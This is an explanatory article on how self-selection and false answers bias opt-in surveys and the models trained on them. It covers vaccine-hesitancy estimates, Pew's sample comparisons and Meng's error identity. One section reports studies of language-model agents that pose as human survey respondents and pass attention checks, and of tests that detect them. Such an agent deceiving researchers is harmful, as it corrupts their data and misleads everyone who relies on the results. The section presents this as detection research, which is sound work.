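# Sampling bias from opt-in surveys and its effect on models used on the wider population

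## Opt-in surveys, target populations and trained models

An opt-in survey is one whose respondents volunteer instead of being selected from a list of the population. They might click on an advertisement, join a panel that pays for completed questionnaires, or vote in a website poll. People who do these things tend to differ from people who don't, in ways that age and schooling only partly capture, and the differences affect anything an analyst computes from the answers. Statisticians call this sampling bias, a systematic difference between the people in the data and the population the analyst wants to describe. When the analyst trains a statistical model on the answers, the bias also affects its predictions about people who never took the survey, many of whom never would.

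In June 2021 the US health department used this approach nationwide to estimate vaccine hesitancy in small areas, to help states and counties with their outreach. ASPE, the department's policy research office, explained the method in *Predictions of Vaccine Hesitancy for COVID-19 Vaccines by Geographic and Sociodemographic Features* (2021). Its analysts used answers from the Household Pulse Survey, which the Census Bureau had collected online between 26 May and 7 June. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a person was hesitant from their age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, marital status, health insurance, household income and state. They then applied the coefficients to the American Community Survey, a much larger Census Bureau survey that records the same traits, to predict hesitancy for every respondent aged 18 or over. They published weighted averages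 of these predictions as the rates for each area.

ASPE's estimates of vaccine hesitancy covered every adult in the country, but the model behind them was based on the few people who had answered a text message or email from the Household Pulse survey. In the survey wave that ended on 10 May, 7.4% responded, according to *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023*. That same month, the survey overstated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 14 percentage points compared with official records, as Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. ASPE called the survey nationally representative and warned users about sampling error, modelling error and the passage of time, but not about non-response. The overrepresentation of vaccinated people probably affected the estimates, because ASPE counted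 anyone already vaccinated as not hesitant, so having too many vaccinated respondents would lower predicted hesitancy. Nobody can work out the size of this effect from the uptake figure alone, because it doesn't show whether the unvaccinated people missing from the survey were refusing the vaccine or just hadn't got round to it.

The Census Bureau picks households for the Household Pulse Survey at random, so it is not an opt-in survey. Self-selection happens afterwards, when people decide whether to reply.

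### Probability samples and opt-in samples

*Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024), a pair of essays for a US federal agency, defines a probability sample as one in which everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The pollster first needs a list to draw from, and Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, uses a list of US home addresses. According to *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), the organisers of a standing online panel usually draw names or addresses at random, approach those people offline, ask them to fill in a first questionnaire online, and then invite them to join. People drop out at each step, whether by declining to join, skipping questionnaires or leaving the panel. Because the organisers know the odds of the original draw, they can give each member a base weight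 that reflects them, as Pew Research Center (2026) does in its American Trends Panel. If one adult in 20,000 was invited, each invited adult represents 20,000 adults before any correction for refusals.

Unlike any quota sample, a random sample comes to resemble the population in every trait as it grows, including traits the pollster never measured or thought of. The political scientist Michael Bailey makes this point in *Modern Polling*, adding that it holds only if everyone the pollster contacts replies.

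Companies find people for opt-in samples through online advertising, self-enrolment and email lists (Pew Research Center, 2026), rather than by drawing them at random from a list of the population. In his half of Bailey and Brick, the statistician J. Michael Brick describes how a panel company intercepts people on the web and offers them rewards or money to join. Recruits fill in a profile, which the company may use to pick members for a particular survey, perhaps with quotas for age and sex. Quotas set the sample's mix of ages, but the young people in it are still people who joined a panel, and they may differ from other young people. A poll on a website doesn't select respondents at all and includes any visitor who chooses to answer.

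Nobody knows a given person's chance of ending up in an opt-in sample, and for some people it is zero. Brick cites a figure of 5% for American adults who do not use the internet, and suspects that they are a small part of everyone who would never join a panel. Vendors also often treat their selection method as a trade secret. According to the Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *A Better Mousetrap*, the inference then rests on the pollster's beliefs about what the sample should look like rather than on the theory of random sampling. Opt-in surveys are still popular because they are fast and much cheaper than random sampling. Brick accepts that they can be defensible where the population varies little on the trait being measured, or where known data already predict the outcome well.

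Model builders have used paid panels on a large scale. In the summer of 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan, working for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had a survey company pay panel members a few dollars each to answer questions and share their Facebook data. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* of 2019 alleges that he trained an algorithm on their answers and page "likes", then used it to produce personality scores for their Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey. The app had 250,000 to 270,000 direct users and collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Respondents selected themselves twice, first by taking the survey and then by agreeing to share their profiles, which half at first refused to do. In 2016, according to The Intercept, the consultancy's chief executive said the surveys had produced a model to predict everyone's personality. The complaint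 concerns deception about privacy and gives no measure of the scores' accuracy.

### Random invitations that few people accept

Many surveys fall between these two designs. Bailey distinguishes a random contact survey, in which the pollster chooses at random whom to approach, from a random sample, which would also need everyone to respond. He reports in *Modern Polling* that in 2018 the *New York Times* and Siena College made 301,921 calls to get 5,612 responses, a rate under 2%. Even careful pollsters get unrepresentative groups when so few people respond. In one Pew poll that Bailey examined, the share of young people was 10 percentage points too low and the share of people with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high.

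The two halves of Bailey and Brick pull in different directions on what follows. Brick holds that probability samples have shown fairly small biases even at low response rates, and that the pollster at least knows something about the people who failed to reply. Bailey's view is that contemporary surveys of every type have stopped being random samples, and that the field needs a theory which admits it. The three vaccine surveys that Bradley and colleagues compared give each man something. All three contacted people by some kind of random draw and questioned them online:

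- Axios-Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, used a panel that Ipsos had recruited by post from an address list, with tablets and internet access for members who had none.
- The Household Pulse, with about 75,000, could reach only the 81% or so of listed households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or an email address.
- The Delphi-Facebook survey, with about 250,000 a week, invited active Facebook users through their news feed.

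By mid-May 2021, the Axios-Ipsos panel was overstating US vaccine uptake by 4.2 percentage points, the Household Pulse survey by 14 and the Facebook survey by 17. The Household Pulse and Facebook surveys had these large errors even though they drew their samples at random. Bradley and colleagues attribute the panel's accuracy more to its laborious recruitment than to later weighting, since its weights were mild.

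A self-selected sample is any sample shaped by people's choice to answer, including opt-in panels and random invitations that nearly everyone declines. Analysts' options for dealing with the resulting bias differ between the two, because only a random invitation leaves a record of who did not answer.

The best-known failure of self-selection predates online panels. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly, mailed about 10 million straw ballots to people listed mostly in telephone directories and car registers, and nearly 2.4 million (24%) were returned. These gave Alf Landon 54% of the presidential vote and Franklin Roosevelt 41%, but Roosevelt won 61%. Textbooks usually blame the list, because people with cars and telephones were supposedly well off in the Depression and voted Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this with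 a Gallup poll from May 1937 that had asked people whether they received and returned a *Digest* ballot, reweighting the answers to match known totals. He estimated that 53.9% of car and telephone owners backed Roosevelt, and that the magazine would have predicted the right winner if everyone on its list had replied. Of its 19.6-point error in Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote, he attributed 5.9 points to the list and 13.7, about 70%, to non-response. An earlier rough calculation from the same poll, by the political scientist Peverill Squire, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response, though Squire also concluded that a full return would have picked Roosevelt. The evidence can't really settle the split, because Gallup filled quotas instead of sampling at random, and only 764 people in the poll said they had received a ballot. Of those, 64% claimed to have returned it, compared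 with the actual return rate of 24%. Lusinchi also had to adjust the non-respondents' answers using a correction derived from the respondents.

### What training minimises and what the user needs

A model has to produce a prediction for each person in a population, while a pollster wants one number for the whole population. The notation used here to describe how those predictions go wrong follows *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022).

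The target population is everyone the model will be used on or used to make claims about. Each person has covariates X, the facts the model receives, and an outcome Y, which it must predict. For ASPE, X included age, education and state, and Y was whether the person was hesitant. Q is the distribution of X and Y in the target population, that is, how common each combination is. Each person also has a selection indicator S, which is 1 if they are in the data and 0 if not. The training distribution P is the distribution of X and Y among people with S = 1.

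The target population depends on how the model is used. If a panel company wants to predict which of its own members will skip the next questionnaire, those members are the target, P and Q are roughly the same, and the panel's differences from the wider population do no harm. Those differences become a problem when someone applies the model to people outside the panel.

Small differences in willingness to answer are enough to make a survey sample differ from the population. Suppose half of all adults have had a vaccine, and 9% of vaccinated adults answer a survey, compared with 6% of unvaccinated adults. Out of every 1,000 adults, 45 vaccinated and 30 unvaccinated people reply, so 60% of respondents are vaccinated.

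A loss function, L, puts a number on how bad a prediction is; the simplest scores 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Risk is the average loss over a distribution. Take a crude model that predicts "vaccinated" for everybody. Its risk over P is 0.40, since 40% of respondents are unvaccinated, and its risk over Q is 0.50. The training data are the respondents from whom a model learns, and the standard method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the prediction rule h with the smallest average loss on them. With enough respondents this comes close to the rule with the smallest risk over P. The user needs a small risk over Q:

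$$h_P=\arg\min_h\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[L(h(X),Y)\big]\qquad\text{but the user bears}\qquad R_Q(h_P)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[L(h_P(X),Y)\big]$$

The left side is the rule with the lowest average loss among people like the respondents, and the right side is that rule's average loss among everyone. Training reduces the loss among everyone only to the extent that P resembles Q.

Held-out data do not reveal the gap, because the respondents whom the analyst sets aside before training to test the model also have S = 1 and come from P. Testing the crude model on them would give an error rate of about 40%, which is correct for respondents.

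Measuring a model's performance on the target population Q requires data from Q or something close to it. Sahoo and colleagues trained models of anxiety and depression scores on the 2021 Household Pulse and kept 448,486 of its responses for the ordinary held-out test. They also tested on 423,807 responses to the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a government telephone survey with a 44% response rate, which they treat as nearly the true Q. More than half of the telephone sample did not respond, so these data may also differ from Q. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) instead creates the bias artificially. In one test, it treats a large political survey as the whole population, draws a skewed sample from it using a chosen rule, and trains a model of voter turnout on that sample. This provides data from both P and Q, but the result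 holds only for the kind of selection the rule describes.

Who responds to a survey can depend on both traits the analyst observes and traits the analyst does not. *Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation* (2025) models response to an online health survey as depending on age, sex and education, and on traits such as trust in health authorities. An analyst can detect a shortage of young respondents by comparing the sample with the census, but can't check for a skew in trust this way because the census doesn't measure it.

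### Luck, false answers and the passage of time

The margin of error published with a poll covers only random sampling error, though readers often take it for the whole error. Random sampling error is the chance variation between samples. Two random samples of 1,000 adults will give slightly different answers, and the difference shrinks as the samples grow. Sampling bias pushes estimates in one direction, and a larger sample recruited the same way does not remove it. The confidence intervals for the Household Pulse missed the true vaccine uptake in almost every wave that Bradley and colleagues checked.

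Sampling bias comes from who answers a survey, and is a separate problem from false answers. A survey could reach a perfectly representative sample of adults and still collect lies about vaccination. Opt-in panels are prone to both problems because the payment also attracts bogus respondents, which are people or programs that fill in anything to collect the reward.

P and Q can diverge over time even without selection. ASPE's model used answers from less than two weeks of 2021, and ASPE advised care in applying the results to other periods. Even a complete census of opinion from those days would have become outdated as people changed their minds. Collecting new answers fixes this, but if respondents are recruited the same way, the new data will still have sampling bias, and that bias may have changed in the meantime. The Household Pulse overestimated vaccine uptake by only a few percentage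 points in January 2021 but by 14 points in May, so part of the rise in vaccination it recorded did not happen.

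## How self-selection and false answers distort an opt-in sample

An online survey misses people who are offline, never see the invitation, won't join a panel, skip a particular questionnaire, or give up partway through it. Those who finish differ from the population in age and schooling, and also in traits the census doesn't record, like political interest and trust in institutions. Paid panels also attract people who answer falsely, and Pew's studies suggest that false answers cause much of the error in American opt-in samples.

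### Who is left at each stage

A panel that recruits online misses people who don't use the internet, and asking members their age only partly reveals this. If most offline people are old, the panel will have too few old people. The company can correct the age mix by adding 80-year-olds who use the internet, but the panel will still leave out everyone who is offline. Panels that recruit by post miss fewer people. The postal address list they use in the US may cover as much as 98% of the population, though some estimates are in the low 90s, according to Mercer and Lau's Pew study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023).

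Among people who are online, recruitment favours those who see the adverts and find a small reward worth their time. Some take surveys constantly. NORC's *Research on "Professional Respondents" in Nonprobability Panels* (2023) looks at people who belong to several panels at once, and cites earlier work that links poor representativeness to how often panel members take part. Researchers can't use demographic questions to identify habitual survey-takers, who might be any age, or heavy internet users. They can identify heavy internet users by asking how often people go online, if a good outside survey has asked the same thing.

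Most of the people missing from a probability panel's survey refused to join the panel or left it before the survey went out. In one of the panels that Mercer and Lau tested, 90% of the members invited to the survey completed it, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone who had refused to join or had since left, was 3%. The cumulative rates for the other two panels were 1.4% and 7%, and opt-in samples have no comparable rate. An analysis of which panel members skip a survey therefore covers only people who had agreed to join, a limit that SSRS, an American survey firm, acknowledges in its study of non-response in 2024 election polls.

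People who join survey panels tend to be politically and civically engaged. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 percentage points, even after Pew had weighted them on volunteering and voter registration. Some of the excess may come from people falsely claiming to have voted, but Mercer and Lau attribute it to too many engaged members. *Do People Trust Enough to Respond to Surveys?* (2025) found that response to the US government's social and economic surveys was also related to trust in government and economic institutions, but found limited evidence of a link for health surveys. *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys* suggests that naming a university or newspaper as the sponsor may put off people who are alienated from institutions, and that a panel that just pays its members may lean less towards the civic-minded.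 If so, paid panels could be closer to the population on this trait than panels recruited by post. Questions about age, sex and education wouldn't reveal the difference in either case.

People next choose whether to answer a survey on a particular subject. Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, measured how political interest affects that choice. In March 2016 he surveyed 1,075 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. He asked a random half to rate politicians straight away and let the other half pick a topic. Of those given a choice, 44% picked politics over films or sport. He then asked everyone the political questions so that he could compare people who wanted to talk about politics with people who didn't. After controlling for age, gender, religiosity, education, race and Hispanic ethnicity, he found that Republicans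 who chose politics rated Barack Obama 14.6 points lower and Hillary Clinton 10.4 points lower than Republicans who chose something else. Democrats who chose politics rated Obama higher than other Democrats did.

In Bailey's full sample these differences mostly cancelled out, so the average rating looked about right, but the gap between the parties was too wide. The sample would have been adequate for a pollster who wanted only the average, but a model trained on it to predict opinion from party would have learned the exaggerated gap. When Bailey ran a similar survey with 2,100 people that May, the differences among Republicans were about half as large and those among Democrats had disappeared, so a correction worked out in one month may not suit another. Everyone in both surveys had already signed up to the website, so the experiment provides no evidence about people who never would.

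Researchers have much less evidence about people who start a survey and abandon it. They could compare these people's early answers with those of people who finished, but they usually keep only completed questionnaires. Payment probably also skews who finishes, since someone who wants the reward has a reason to reach the end, while a bored but honest person can close the page.

### Pew's comparison of opt-in and probability samples

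In June and July 2021, Mercer and Lau gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 US adults, for a total of 29,937. The opt-in companies filled quotas for age, sex, race and education. Pew weighted all six samples the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks, such as smoking, marital status and receipt of government benefits, mostly taken from large federal surveys. For each benchmark, Mercer and Lau averaged the absolute gap between the sample's figure and the official one across the possible answers. They then averaged the results over all 28 benchmarks.

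The opt-in samples had an average error of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the probability panels. Even the most accurate opt-in sample had a larger average error (5.0) than the least accurate probability panel (3.0). The error exceeded 5 points in 43 of 84 comparisons for the opt-in samples and in 9 of 84 for the panels. The benchmarks aren't perfect, and a different set would have given somewhat different averages.

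Opt-in errors were much larger for some groups than for others. On the 25 benchmarks that Pew could break down by group, the opt-in error averaged 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for both groups on the probability panels. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in error averaged 2.6 points.

The opt-in panels might have attracted an unusual set of young people, or some respondents might have lied about being young. Mercer and Lau's most telling evidence comes from questions about four government benefits: food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation. Official data show that 0.1% of adults received three or four of these in the previous year, but 6% to 9% of respondents in the opt-in samples said they had. Self-selection could explain this without false answers only if such people were some 60 to 90 times as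 common in the samples as in the country. Among respondents who reported being under 30, the figure was 15% to 18%. A simpler explanation is that some respondents say yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults answered yes to at least ten of 16 yes/no questions, as did 15% of under-30s and 19% of Hispanic adults, compared with 1% to 2% of each group on the probability panels. Hardly anyone recorded as 65 or over did this. Mercer and Lau suggest that the survey's format may have contributed to this pattern, since the birth-year menu started with the most recent years and an older age took longer to pick.

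Bogus respondents don't explain every error. The opt-in samples underestimated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 percentage points, but a habit of answering yes would tend to raise that figure. People without jobs may be overrepresented because they have more time for surveys.

In a Pew study, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) collected over 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They counted an interview as bogus if the person took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, gave several answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. By that definition, 4% to 7% of interviews in the opt-in and crowdsourced samples were bogus, compared with 1% in the panels recruited by post. Companies struggle to keep bogus respondents out because most of them pass the usual checks.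 In this study, 84% passed an attention question and 87% didn't answer suspiciously fast. About 30% of the bogus respondents claimed to be Hispanic, compared with 10% of everyone interviewed.

### How false answers turn into group differences

In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov made international news by reporting that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth (Undark, *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, 2024). The following month, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its probability panel the same question, word for word, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. The polls also differed on abortion: 48% of under-30s in the opt-in poll said it should always be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's. Pew attributes the difference to bogus respondents.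 This is an inference, because Pew couldn't inspect the original respondents one by one, but it fits Pew's earlier findings, such as a 2022 test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

A little arithmetic shows how few bogus respondents this takes. Let *p* be the share of genuine respondents in a group who hold a view, *b* the share of the group's records that are bogus, and *a* the share of bogus respondents who say yes. Then

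$$\text{recorded share}=(1-b)\,p+b\,a$$

Suppose 3% of both young adults and people over 65 really agree that the Holocaust is a myth, and bogus respondents always agree. The recorded share among young adults reaches 20% once about 17.5% of the "young" records are bogus. That is close to the 15% of under-30s who said yes to nearly everything in Pew's 2021 opt-in samples, although those samples came from other polls. If almost no bogus respondents claim to be over 65, the recorded share for that group stays at about 3%. A model trained on these records would predict a 17-point gap between young and old that doesn't exist.

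False answers are measurement error, which means that a person's record is wrong. Selection determines who has a record, and in a survey affected only by selection, every record is still accurate. The two are easy to confuse because bogus respondents also choose to join. But if a 45-year-old claims to be 22 and agrees with every statement, the record is false, and changing how often such people appear in the sample would not correct it. In the notation used earlier, selection changes which values of X and Y the analyst sees, while a bogus answer replaces the true values with false ones.

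A model can't tell the difference. It receives a column for age and a column for the answer, and it learns whatever association the two columns contain. Courtney Kennedy, who then ran survey research at Pew, gives an example in which the association is backwards. Her lecture *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* compares military service across the 2021 samples:

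| Share who have served in the military | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over | Hispanic adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official benchmark | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Probability panels | 7% | 17% | 9% |
| Opt-in samples | 27% | 17% | 29% |

Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to have served, but a model trained on the opt-in samples would predict the opposite. The probability panels overstate service in every group but correctly show that it is more common among older Americans.

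Kennedy argues that better modelling can correct an unusual sample if people answer honestly, but can't correct for answers given in bad faith. This overstates what modelling can do, because it can't recover traits nobody measured, but she is right that bogus answers are the harder problem. Weighting and similar corrections assume that people recorded as young or Hispanic really are, so they may give extra weight to respondents who made up those details.

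### Screening out bogus respondents

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of deleting false records from an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults that ran just after the November 2024 presidential election.

- Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station (10% said they had) or using a made-up social media site. One yes was enough for a flag.
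- A commercial prescreening service asked a few questions before the survey and checked each person's device and location. Pew let everyone continue and recorded who had failed.
- For voter-file matching, Pew asked for a name and address and looked for them in a national database of registered voters. It counted anyone without a match as screened out.

Mercer then reweighted the remaining respondents and compared the results:

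| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents flagged | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| "Yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, aged 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| The same, Hispanic adults | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Average effect of listing an answer first, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
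| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Trap questions did best at removing people who say yes to everything, but this isn't an independent test, because trap questions work by catching people who say yes. A fairer test is whether a method reduces the effect of answer order, since careless respondents favour answers near the top of a list. Trap questions and prescreening each cut that effect roughly in half. Prescreening discarded far more people for about the same gain, so many of them were probably genuine respondents.

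Voter-file matching, a check for measurement error, made the sample worse by adding a new round of selection. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their details, and Pew found 73% of those in the file. Of the people who agreed, 12% had answered yes to ten or more questions, a sign of bogus answers, compared with 3% of those who declined. Matching therefore removed thousands of honest people who valued their privacy, along with people who weren't registered to vote, but kept some bogus respondents who gave details that matched, possibly somebody else's.

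Before any screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied on 48%, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. Every method of screening moved the estimate further from the result. Mercer's explanation is that two errors had cancelled out in the unscreened survey, because the genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris while the bogus ones claimed to have voted for Trump. Respondents who gave nonsensical written answers, for instance, favoured Trump by 29 points. Bogus respondents don't seem to favour one party consistently. In the 2021 samples, the people who said yes to everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points, so they may just name whoever won. Pew had weighted the survey on age, sex, education, race and region, so the lean towards Harris among genuine respondents came from something those traits don't capture.

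A similar effect may explain an odd result from 2021, when the opt-in samples estimated turnout more accurately than the probability panels and came within 3 points of the official figure. In the 2024 survey, "voted" was the last answer listed, where careless respondents rarely look. Trap questions and prescreening both raised estimated turnout among registered voters from 84% to 87%, further from the true figure of about 77%.

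### Respondents that are AI systems

The bogus respondents in these studies are mostly easy to recognise when checked, because their answers contradict each other. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that software can now avoid such contradictions. He built a program around a commercial language model, gave it an age, income, education and home state for each run, and had it store its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Each answer was plausible, but together the answers were too uniform. Among its invented respondents, 94.3% of those over 65 owned their homes and none of those under 30 did. A model trained on such records would learn the language model's stereotypes about age, and these errors would be much harder to spot than obviously false answers.

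Westwood showed that this can happen, but not how often it does. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey is far easier than lasting for months on a panel that verifies identities and tracks behaviour, and that he withheld his code. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply, and one of the five is employed by Prolific, which sells access to online respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a 2026 preprint funded by Prolific flagged as probably not human fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood responded that nobody outside Prolific can verify its detection tool.

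Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they tried their checks on people first. They gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents. Only five of the tests reliably passed people and stopped a good share of the agents. The other seven missed agents or flagged too many people, so an analyst using them could badly misjudge how many respondents were machines. When the five good tests were combined, 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent given only simple instructions failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a Mechanical Turk sample. These samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents each, and a person who looks up answers or pastes in text can also fail.

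One AI agent passed every check it attempted, but its designer knew exactly what the checks were, and running it cost $6.23 per survey when the survey paid $1. That cost is a large part of the protection against such agents for now, and it may not last. The checks may also miss real people who get help from a chatbot, which is common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

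Large-scale fraud is mainly a problem for surveys that anyone can join. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026 gives the example of someone with five fake accounts, who would make $30,000 a month if each account completed 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey. A member of Pew's own panel has one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so they could make $22 a month. Pew has an interest in this comparison, but the reasoning holds for any panel that chooses its own members.

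### Where opt-in samples do well

Opt-in samples are quick, cheap and accurate enough for some purposes. Pew got its 11,114 opt-in interviews in six days, whereas for its own panel it has to recruit by letter and offer a telephone option for people who don't like answering online. Companies also promote opt-in samples as an affordable way to interview many people from small groups, but Pew found the worst errors among young and Hispanic adults.

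Opt-in samples have a better record in elections. All six samples in Mercer and Lau's comparison estimated candidates' shares of the 2020 vote to within 2 points on average. According to *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research concluded in 2013 that opt-in samples had often done well in electoral polling, but that the evidence was less clear elsewhere. The formula above suggests one reason. If 8% of respondents are bogus and split evenly between two candidates, a candidate with a true share of 48% gets 48.2% in the survey. If the same 8% all claim a trait that 3% of people really have, the survey shows nearly 11%. A good election forecast is therefore weak evidence that the same panel would suit a model that has to predict something rare.

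Probability samples are sometimes less accurate than opt-in samples. In one example from Kennedy's lecture, 33% of adults had a retirement savings account according to the benchmark, compared with 46% in the opt-in samples and 51% in the probability panels. Enns and Marshall (2026), who both work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that researchers should stop treating random selection as a guarantee of accuracy. However, Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025) found in *Against All Odds* that non-response bias in probability surveys hadn't grown as response rates fell. Opt-in surveys were less accurate than probability surveys in 11 of the 13 comparisons that Kennedy lists, and just as accurate in the other two.

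## Why a larger opt-in sample does not remove the error

The typical error of a random sample shrinks as the sample grows, so a random survey of two million people is more trustworthy than one of a thousand. This reasoning doesn't hold when people choose for themselves whether to answer, and a formula in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows why. The formula splits the error of a sample average into three factors, and the number of respondents directly sets only one of them.

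### Meng's identity

Take a population of N people, of whom n are in the data, and let f = n/N be the share of the population in the data. Each person has a selection indicator S (1 if they are in the data, 0 if not) and a value Y, such as 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated. Now imagine drawing one person from the whole population, with everybody equally likely to come up. The expected value of S for that person is f. The expected value of S times Y is the sum of the respondents' values divided by N, which is f times the respondents' average. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the respondents' average, so its error is

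$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\frac{\mathbb{E}[SY]}{\mathbb{E}[S]}-\mathbb{E}[Y]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[SY]-\mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[S]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{f}$$

Here the left side is the respondents' average minus the population's average. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since S is always 0 or 1 and averages f, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Substituting that in gives Meng's identity:

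$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

The first factor, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and the value being measured. The middle factor falls as the data cover more of the population, and reaches zero when they cover everyone. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of Y in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes/no question.

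The formula gives the correct error for the vaccine example from the first section. Half of all adults were vaccinated, and 9% of the vaccinated answered, compared with 6% of the unvaccinated. That makes f 0.075, so the three factors are about 0.057 for ρ, 3.51 for the middle factor and 0.5 for σ. Their product is 0.10, which matches the 10 points by which the survey's 60% exceeded the true 50%.

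The identity is exact because every step in its derivation is algebra. It doesn't depend on a model of why people answer, and the imaginary random draw is only a way of writing averages. The recorded values must be true, though, which fails for the bogus respondents described in the last section.

In a random sample, a person's chance of selection is unrelated to their Y, so ρ is zero on average and differs from zero in any one sample only by chance. Setting the usual formula for the variance of a random sample's average equal to the average squared error from the identity gives an average ρ² of 1/(N−1), so ρ is typically about 1/√N in size. For the roughly 140 million people who voted in the 2016 US presidential election, that is 0.00008. Substituting 1/√N for ρ in the identity cancels the population size and leaves an error of about σ/√n, which is why a random poll of 1,000 people is about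 as accurate in a large country as in a small one. When people choose whether to respond, their choice may be related to Y, so ρ may not be this small.

### The 2016 election

Meng measured ρ in practice using the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an academic survey that recruited most of its respondents from the opt-in panel of the polling company YouGov. He used the unweighted answers of the 35,829 respondents whom voter records confirmed had voted. Once each state had counted its votes, he knew every term in the identity except ρ and could solve for it. Across the states, ρ centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters, but for Donald Trump's it was nearly always negative and averaged about −0.005, which means his supporters were less likely to be in the data.

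A correlation of −0.005 sounds like nothing. Meng guessed, very roughly, that all the polls before the election might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With f = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the identity gives

$$-0.005\times\sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}}\times 0.5\approx-0.025$$

The polls would understate Trump's share by 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample has a typical error of 2.5 points when 0.5/√n = 0.025, which makes n equal to 400. This is the bias-adjusted effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. In general it is approximately

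$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

If 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer a survey and 1.05% of everyone else does, that small difference is enough to make 2.3 million answers only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400 for estimating his support. The effective sample size falls by 99.98%.

An analyst who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would also publish a margin of error below 0.07 points for an estimate that was off by 2.5 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Even the comparison with 400 random answers slightly overstates the big sample's value. Averaging in a second random sample of 400 would help, because it would probably miss by a different amount and perhaps in the other direction, whereas a second self-selected sample would tend to miss in the same direction as the first.

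The 2.3 million responses are hypothetical, but the state results show the same pattern in actual answers. Conventional 95% intervals around the survey's estimates of Trump's share contained the result in only three of 51 places (the 50 states and Washington DC), all with small electorates. These estimates were unweighted, whereas pollsters weight their data in practice.

Suppose the pollsters had kept going until they reached half of all eligible voters, some 115 million people, with the same imbalance as before, so that 47.5% of Trump's supporters answered and 52.5% of the rest did. The middle factor drops to 1, but ρ rises to 0.05, and the error is 0.05 × 1 × 0.5, or 2.5 points again. Fifty times as many answers are still only as accurate as a random sample of 400. A larger f would shrink the error if ρ stayed fixed, but a company that doubles its advertising, and so doubles everybody's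 chance of joining, raises ρ by enough to cancel the gain. More recruits reduce the error only if they come disproportionately from the kinds of people who were missing.

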